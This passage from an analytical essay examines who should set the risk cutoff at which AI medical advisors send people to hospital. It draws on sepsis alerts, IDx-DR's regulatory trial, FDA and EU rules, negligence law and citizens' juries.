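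In 2025 Penda and OpenAI published results from 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool also ran in the background for the other clinicians, without showing them its alerts. They left a red alert unresolved in about 40% of visits, compared with about 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts.

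These results are encouraging, but they compare the tuned tool with no tool. Nobody compared Penda's alert levels with the developer's defaults, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from local tuning. There was also no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to write the report, so a trial by someone with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

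A case from the United States shows a hospital choosing an operating point more directly. Epic, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a score that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended that hospitals alert staff at some score between 5 and 8 and left them to choose. The University of Michigan's hospital used 6. In 2021 researchers there published the results for 38,455 hospital stays:

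| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

At this setting the score caught 33% of sepsis cases, with about seven false alarms for each case it caught. These figures overstate how useful it was, because doctors had often spotted the sepsis themselves. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. If those are the only patients an alert could have helped, there were about 37 alerts that could not have helped for each one that could. That could still be worthwhile if a nurse can check a patient in two minutes, but probably not if each alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics. The hospital is much better placed than Epic to know which happens on its wards.

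Choosing a different cutoff within Epic's range would have changed the balance between false reassurance and false alarm, but not how well the model separated patients with the condition from those without it. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63 in Michigan, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The local test was therefore valuable mainly because it revealed that the product was worse than advertised, which no choice of cutoff could have fixed.

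Local monitoring may also catch problems sooner. In April 2020, when the first wave of COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, the score set off so many false alerts that the Michigan hospital switched them off. Staff on the wards could see the problem immediately, while a company watching an average across hundreds of hospitals might have taken longer to notice it.

But Michigan is a large university hospital with its own statisticians. A rural clinic may have nobody who can collect a few hundred cases, decide which were emergencies and fit a cutoff to them. There, "local choice" would mean accepting the default or guessing. If it is based on good evidence, Epic's recommended range suits both kinds of organisation reasonably well, since it gives the large hospital room to choose and protects the small one from an absurd setting.

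### Incentives in both directions

Companies and hospitals also have interests of their own, and these don't all favour the same error.

| Organisation | Its interest | Likely effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer worried about lawsuits and headlines | Avoid a death that people can trace to its product | More false alarms |
| Developer competing for users | Keep people from finding the advisor alarmist | More false reassurance |
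| Hospital paid for each visit | Fill its beds | More false alarms |
| Crowded hospital with a fixed budget | Keep people away | More false reassurance |
| Insurer that pays for visits | Reduce claims | More false reassurance |

OpenAI has stated the first of these interests in its own policy. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its needs, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others. That is an ordinary aim for a business, and it was honest to publish it. But reputational harm is a poor guide to actual harm. A missed emergency can leave an identifiable victim and a grieving family who may sue, while a thousand wasted trips are spread over a thousand people, most of whom will never know that the bad advice resulted from someone's decision to accept more false alarms. Liability probably also gives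 companies more reason to avoid missed emergencies than false alarms.

One reply is that everyone who gives medical advice has such interests. Doctors worry about lawsuits too, and many hospitals are paid by the visit. This is fair, but it supports checking doctors and hospitals as well, not trusting companies. Another reply is that opposing pressures may partly cancel out. This is weak, because the pressures could balance at any cutoff, and there is no reason to expect it to be the one patients would choose.

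A better answer is to separate the people who set the cutoff from those who gain by it. A hospital could have its emergency physicians set the ratio without its finance department, and a developer could keep the decision away from its growth team. This would help only if outsiders could see the result, because employees who disagree with commercial or legal priorities can be overruled, as some of OpenAI's reviewers reportedly were over the Tumbler Ridge account.

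### One default in place of thousands of judgements

A change to a popular AI advisor's default affects all its users at once. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each day describes symptoms that have a 5% to 6% chance of being dangerous. That is 40,000 people, about 2,200 of whom are in danger. If OpenAI raised the cutoff for advising people to seek care from 5% to 6%, the next day ChatGPT would advise all 40,000 to wait instead. No single doctor could make a mistake on that scale. When thousands of doctors and nurses each use their own judgement, some are too cautious and others not cautious enough, and patients can get a second opinion, which asking the same chatbot again does little to provide.

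*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason to be wary of this much influence. OpenAI says it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Following the user's instructions avoids this problem for most requests, but not when someone asks whether to go to hospital without indicating how they weigh false reassurance against false alarm. The model still has to use some ratio between the two, and it will use the developer's if nobody else has supplied one.

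Still, leaving the balance to thousands of individual clinicians has its own problems. A patient's advice can depend on which nurse answers the phone, which the patient doesn't choose, and nobody can correct a cutoff that exists only in a doctor's head. People can measure, argue about and change a shared default. The main danger is a single default that deployers and users can't adjust. If a hospital can move the default within a range, and the patient can move it again, the developer's mistake does much less damage.

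### Keeping the setting secret

Most of these arguments assume that outsiders can find out what developers and deployers chose, which is difficult at present. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that, according to the province's attorney general, the company had refused to give the government the conversations. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the account fell just short of the old threshold or well above it.

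OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans or the error rate of its age prediction. OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

OpenAI has good reasons for some of this secrecy. The conversations are private, and a detailed account of what triggers a police referral would help a careful attacker avoid one. OpenAI could reduce the privacy problem by letting a few independent reviewers read a sample under strict confidentiality. The risk of evasion is a good reason to keep the exact triggers secret, but not to withhold how many referrals turned out to be mistaken.

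Neither reason applies to the cutoff in a health advisor. A cutoff contains nobody's private information, and people with chest pain have no motive to trick a chatbot into telling them to stay at home. Someone might exaggerate their symptoms to get a recommendation to go to hospital, but they can already do that without knowing the cutoff, and they can go to hospital without a recommendation. A developer could therefore publish its default cutoff, the range it allows deployers to use, and how many errors of each kind it expects at each end of that range.

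The deploying organisation would have to publish its own setting too, because it may have changed the developer's default. A hospital may have good reason to raise the cutoff from 5% to 8% on a night when patients are waiting in corridors. If it does so without saying so, a woman with a 6% risk will think her symptoms don't warrant a visit, although they would have warranted one the night before. If the advisor told her why, she might still agree to wait, and she would know to go if she got any worse.

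## The case for letting professional bodies, regulators, courts and the public decide

Professional bodies, regulators, courts and the public can all challenge the cutoff a company sets for its AI advisor, and none of them has an advisor to sell. But they know less than the company about how people use the advisor, so they depend on others for evidence.

### Professional bodies

Emergency doctors see the effects of both false reassurance and false alarm, because they treat patients who waited too long with a clot in the lung as well as many who could have stayed at home. Courts and hospitals already use medical associations' standards to judge good care, so if one of these associations set a limit on errors, it would probably influence companies even without a law behind it.

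Radiologists have a standard that could help set this balance. The Royal College of Radiologists describes how competently people should report chest X-rays, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that AI should do at least as well before it clears normal X-rays with no human check. In the studies it cites, systems set up for this job had a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28–67%, so radiologists would still have to read between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays. That adds little work if they would otherwise have read them all. A symptom advisor with the same error rates would send a similar share of people who were not in danger to hospital, which would be far more harmful.

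No professional body seems to have set error limits for AI advice to patients in 2025 or 2026. The nearest attempt is guidance from September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. They recommend that hospitals check AI tools locally and keep monitoring them, but they don't set a maximum for false reassurance or false alarms.

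Researchers who need a target for this balance have to borrow one. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 2,000 messages from American Medicaid patients to their care teams. Doctors judged that 165 described a hazard. For AI working without a doctor, the researchers required 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which they based on the trial of IDx-DR, an AI test for diabetic eye disease. No tool or combination of tools met this target, and the best balanced single tool reached 59% on both measures.

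The borrowed target was doubtful because some of the hazards in the messages needed urgent attention. Diabetic eye disease, by contrast, usually develops over years, and a patient whom the test misses can be tested again the next year.

Two arrangements met a second target, which required at least 80% sensitivity and had clinicians check every flagged message. The table compares these arrangements with checking no messages and checking all messages.

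| Per 1,000 messages | Hazards missed | Messages checked | Extra needless checks per extra hazard found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 83 | 0 | – |
| First arrangement | 12 | 729 | 9 |
| Second arrangement | 5 | 878 | 20 |
| Check all | 0 | 1,000 | 23 |

The second arrangement is the best choice only for a clinic that thinks a missed hazard is between 20 and 23 times as bad as a needless check. A clinic that sets the ratio higher should have its clinicians read every message. Nobody could learn this from the 80% target, so a professional panel would do more good by publishing a table like this one than by announcing a minimum sensitivity.

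An equivalent of the trauma panels for AI advice would need:

1. An agreed definition of an emergency, so that different companies' error rates are comparable.
2. Records of what happened to people after they got the advice. Developers have the conversations and hospitals have the outcomes, so somebody has to link them.
3. A cost ratio for each boundary between kinds of advice, such as hospital or GP, and GP or home.
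4. Patients among its voting members.
5. Access to the products that people actually use, including after each update.

Eye care has a precedent for bringing regulators and developers together. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, by Abràmoff and Cunningham, proposes building AI for eye images on the ethical principles of autonomy, equity and avoiding harm. Cunningham worked for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR. A panel needs people with that knowledge, but developers could give evidence without voting on the ratio.

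The obvious difficulty is speed, since the trauma panels took five or ten years over each revision and AI models change every few months. But a panel wouldn't have to approve each model. If it published how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, as a ratio, developers could calculate the cutoff for every new model and outsiders could check it. The ratios would need revising less often than the models, because people's views of how bad it is to miss a clot change slowly.

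### Regulators and the IDx-DR thresholds

A regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker has measured how often it gives false reassurance and how often it gives false alarms. Because the rule applies to every competitor, a company that takes these measurements doesn't lose business to one that skips them.

FDA did this with IDx-DR, software that decides whether someone with diabetes should see an eye specialist, using photographs of the retinas taken by staff at a primary care clinic. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial of 900 people that led to the decision. The company behind the software paid for the trial, and FDA advised on the trial's goals and statistics.

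Before the trial, the researchers set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but they defined success as ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The software found 173 of the 198 people with the disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Allowing for chance, its true sensitivity could have been as low as 82%, so the trial didn't prove it was above 85%.

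A later paper, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024), gives different goals, with FDA's thresholds at 80% for both measures. Clinical experts from around the world had agreed on these thresholds through a Delphi process, a multi-round survey like the one in the English trauma project. Both papers give the same minimums of 75% and 77.5%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect what the trial had to prove.

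The next table applies each pair of figures to 1,000 people with diabetes, 240 of whom have the eye disease, about the same share as in the trial.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to rule out | 75% | 77.5% | 60 | 171 |
| Goal, 2024 paper | 80% | 80% | 48 | 152 |
| Goal, 2018 paper | 85% | 82.5% | 36 | 133 |
| Trial result, adjusted | 87.2% | 90.7% | 31 | 71 |

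The 2018 paper explains why sensitivity matters more. A missed patient may not get the care they need, but a mistaken referral shouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment, because an eye specialist examines everyone the software refers. The software also did best on the most serious cases, finding 37 of 38 people whose sight was under threat. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes in the usual way found only 33% to 73% of cases.

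None of this explains why the goal was 85% and not 80% or 90%. The 2018 paper attributes the figures to "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, gives almost the same explanation. Apparently the number of patients the company expected to recruit had some influence on the goal. Neither document mentions how many needless referrals would be worth making to find one more case.

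FDA's rules for this type of device require makers to test and report their error rates but set no minimum. Researchers have nonetheless treated the figures above as a general rule. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2020 study, calls them cutoffs that FDA "mandated". Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for a rival product that FDA cleared in 2022.

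Among the same 1,000 people, the rival's goals would allow 7 more missed cases and 34 fewer needless referrals than IDx-DR's. The rival's goals are better only for someone who thinks a missed case is less than about 5 times as bad as a needless referral. Korean software for screening similar photographs goes much further toward avoiding missed cases, with cutoffs set for 99% sensitivity, according to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*. Regulators therefore haven't settled on one balance even for this well-studied disease.

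A strict minimum can also do harm by keeping out a less accurate product that would reach more people. The 2024 trial tested a version of the eye test for a cheaper handheld camera, which clinics with little money could more easily use. Its sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 87.2% for the original. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that the handheld version would still find more disease if it reached at least 7% more patients.

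For example, suppose 1,000 people have the disease. The original test reaches 150 of them and detects 131, while the handheld version reaches 200 and detects 163. A regulator can account for this wider reach by considering how many people would otherwise go untested. But it should treat the company's forecast with caution, because some clinics might replace the better original test with the cheaper handheld one.

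### What American and European rules leave to the maker

Many AI advisors will never go through a trial like that one. In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance on software that helps health professionals make decisions. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from the body.
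2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a professional's judgement without replacing it.
4. The professional can check the basis for its recommendations.

The FDA also doesn't plan to enforce its rules when clinical decision support software gives only one recommendation, as long as no other would be clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies remain and that the revised guidance is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

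Urgent decisions mostly stay under review, as these examples from the guidance illustrate:

| FDA doesn't plan to enforce device rules | FDA does plan to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommending care for long-term back pain | Recommending care for back pain after a serious injury |
| Suggesting diagnoses from symptoms and test results | Raising an alarm for stroke or sepsis |

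FDA's reason is that people rely too heavily on software when they have no time to consider anything else. That applies even more to a frightened patient with no medical training. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device under the guidance. But a separate FDA policy concentrates on software that gives patients a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation, and the agency leaves some lower-risk software alone, including programs that ask about symptoms and recommend what type of health care facility to visit.

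A product's legal status also depends on its maker's intended use, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that advises a breathless person to stay at home may therefore fall outside the FDA oversight that applies to a hospital's sepsis alarm.

The EU's AI Act covers emergencies more directly, classing systems that triage emergency patients or sort emergency calls as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, test the systems against thresholds defined in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions. The Act's wording fits systems used in hospitals and dispatch centres better than a general chatbot asked about chest pain.

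These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act sets no maximum rate for either error. The remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment. The provider of an emergency triage system can also certify its own compliance, unless the system is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

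ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, assigns the judgement in a similar way. The manufacturer's top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. Its staff estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks, and check the remaining risks against the policy. The standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk. A manufacturer that rates each harm separately could easily accept a huge number of false alarms because each one looks minor, but the standard also requires it to consider the overall risk.

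These rules arguably still let developers decide, but developers have to write down their judgement, and European authorities can demand the documents and restrict a product they consider dangerous. That is a real check, but patients can't see the documents. Regulators could fix this by making providers publish the ratio they used to weigh false reassurance against false alarm, as well as the accuracy.

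### Courts

A court listens to the person who was harmed, can make a company hand over its records, and can order it to pay. A court can also act when professional bodies and regulators have failed to.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula in a case about an unattended barge that had broken loose. A defendant is negligent if the burden of taking a precaution was less than the probability of the harm it could have prevented multiplied by the size of that harm. For an AI advisor, the precaution is to send the person to hospital. The test then becomes the rule that sets the cutoff, and advice to wait is negligent if the person's risk is above F/(F + M).

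To apply this rule, a court must decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, just as a developer must. Suppose an advisor told a man with a 4% risk of an emergency to wait, and he died. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the advice was careless, because the expected harm of waiting was about twice that of seeking care. If it is only 10 times as bad, the advice was reasonable despite his death. In medical cases, courts often avoid this calculation by asking what competent doctors normally do, which leaves the choice to the profession.

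The Supreme Court of Washington state overruled the medical profession in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, and her eye doctors had not tested the pressure in her eyes until she was 32. Doctors didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

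The court was right about the test but paid too little attention to the consequences of a wrong result. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people (an invented figure), it would give about 1,250 false alarms for each real case. The people who would get those false alarms were not in court. The following year, the state legislature passed a law intended to restore the professional standard.

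Lawsuits give companies a reason to favour caution, though one old case can't prove that courts generally do. The breathlessness advisor from earlier missed 20 emergencies at a cutoff of 10% and 5 at a cutoff of 3%, and the lower cutoff added 270 false alarms. Suppose each missed emergency does $15,000 of harm on average and each false alarm does $1,000. Lowering the cutoff would prevent $225,000 of harm and cause $270,000, so the company should leave it at 10%. But if a third of the people it wrongly reassured won full compensation, and nobody sued over a wasted trip, the lower cutoff would save the company $75,000.

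Few people are likely to sue over a wasted trip, because the loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Jurors who know that a man died may also find it hard to imagine how harmless a 4% risk looked beforehand.

Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a company with a sensible cutoff should win its case, but it is hard for companies to predict what a court would consider sensible. At present, a company that writes down how many missed emergencies it will accept may be supplying evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to leave the ratio unstated. If a professional body or regulator published a ratio, companies could rely on it and judges could compare a company's choice with it.

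Contracts can also settle in advance who pays for errors. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability in place of the clinicians who use it, an exceptional arrangement. The company that chose the cutoff therefore pays for missed disease, though patients and insurers still pay for needless appointments.

### The public

Members of the public may be wrongly reassured, pay for false alarms, and wait behind people who did not need to come to hospital. This gives them a strong claim to decide how much each error matters. Elected politicians can decide for them, as English ministers now do with the spending limit for medicines, but voters rarely get to consider one such choice on its own.

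The public could help set this balance through a citizens' jury, a small, broadly representative group that hears from specialists, questions them, and agrees on recommendations. *Evaluating the use of citizens’ juries in food policy* gives typical sizes of 12–16 people in Britain and 18–24 in the United States.

*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* reports that an Australian jury considered in March and April 2023 in what circumstances, if any, the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The organisers invited people at random and selected 30 adults who reflected the population in age, education, location and other respects. The jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online and three days together in Sydney. They recommended an independently governed charter for AI in health care and made further recommendations on benefits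 and harms, bias, patients' choices and the evaluation of products. The jurors were not asked to set an acceptable rate of missed disease, and did not do so.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how two British juries weighed the accuracy of AI systems against their ability to explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for the medical decisions, which concerned strokes and kidney transplants. But accuracy combines false reassurance and false alarms, so this preference doesn't indicate which error they would rather avoid.

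A jury on breast screening came closer to weighing false reassurance against false alarm. A 1999 editorial, *Should a mammographic screening programme carry the warning*, argued that such a jury would give the public a balanced account of screening and a say in the decision. Researchers in New Zealand later asked eleven women in their forties whether the government should offer free mammograms to all women their age. Most were in favour at first, but after hearing the evidence on benefits, false alarms and missed cancers, they voted 10 to 1 against.

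That result is very different from the American survey in which 37% of women would accept 10,000 or more false positives for each life saved. The questions and countries differed, and eleven women is a small sample, but the change of mind suggests that people may answer differently once they have studied the harms. But a vote for or against screening doesn't give developers a number they could use.

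Jurors can make more exact comparisons. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* describes a Canadian jury on drugs for very rare diseases that met for two and a half days. Its members rated and ranked four criteria, such as how much patients would gain, and chose which of several treatments to fund.

A jury on AI advice could choose between pairs of error rates in the same way. The organisers could present the breathlessness advisor's two cutoffs, one giving 20 missed emergencies and 180 false alarms, the other 5 missed emergencies and 450 false alarms. A juror who preferred the second would accept 18 more false alarms for each missed emergency prevented. The organisers could then describe a change that added 50 false alarms for each missed emergency prevented. If most jurors accepted 18 but refused 50, the cutoff should be between about 2% and 5%. A developer could use that range directly,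 and the jurors could publish their reasons, as accountability for reasonableness requires.

One small jury may not reflect the public. If 40% of people wanted a ratio above 50, a randomly chosen jury of 15 would still have a majority of such people about one time in five. The organisers' choice of specialists could also sway the result. Holding several juries with different specialists would show how much the answer depends on who takes part. If one jury's range were 18 to 50 and another's were 20 to 60, a company would find it hard to defend a ratio of 5.
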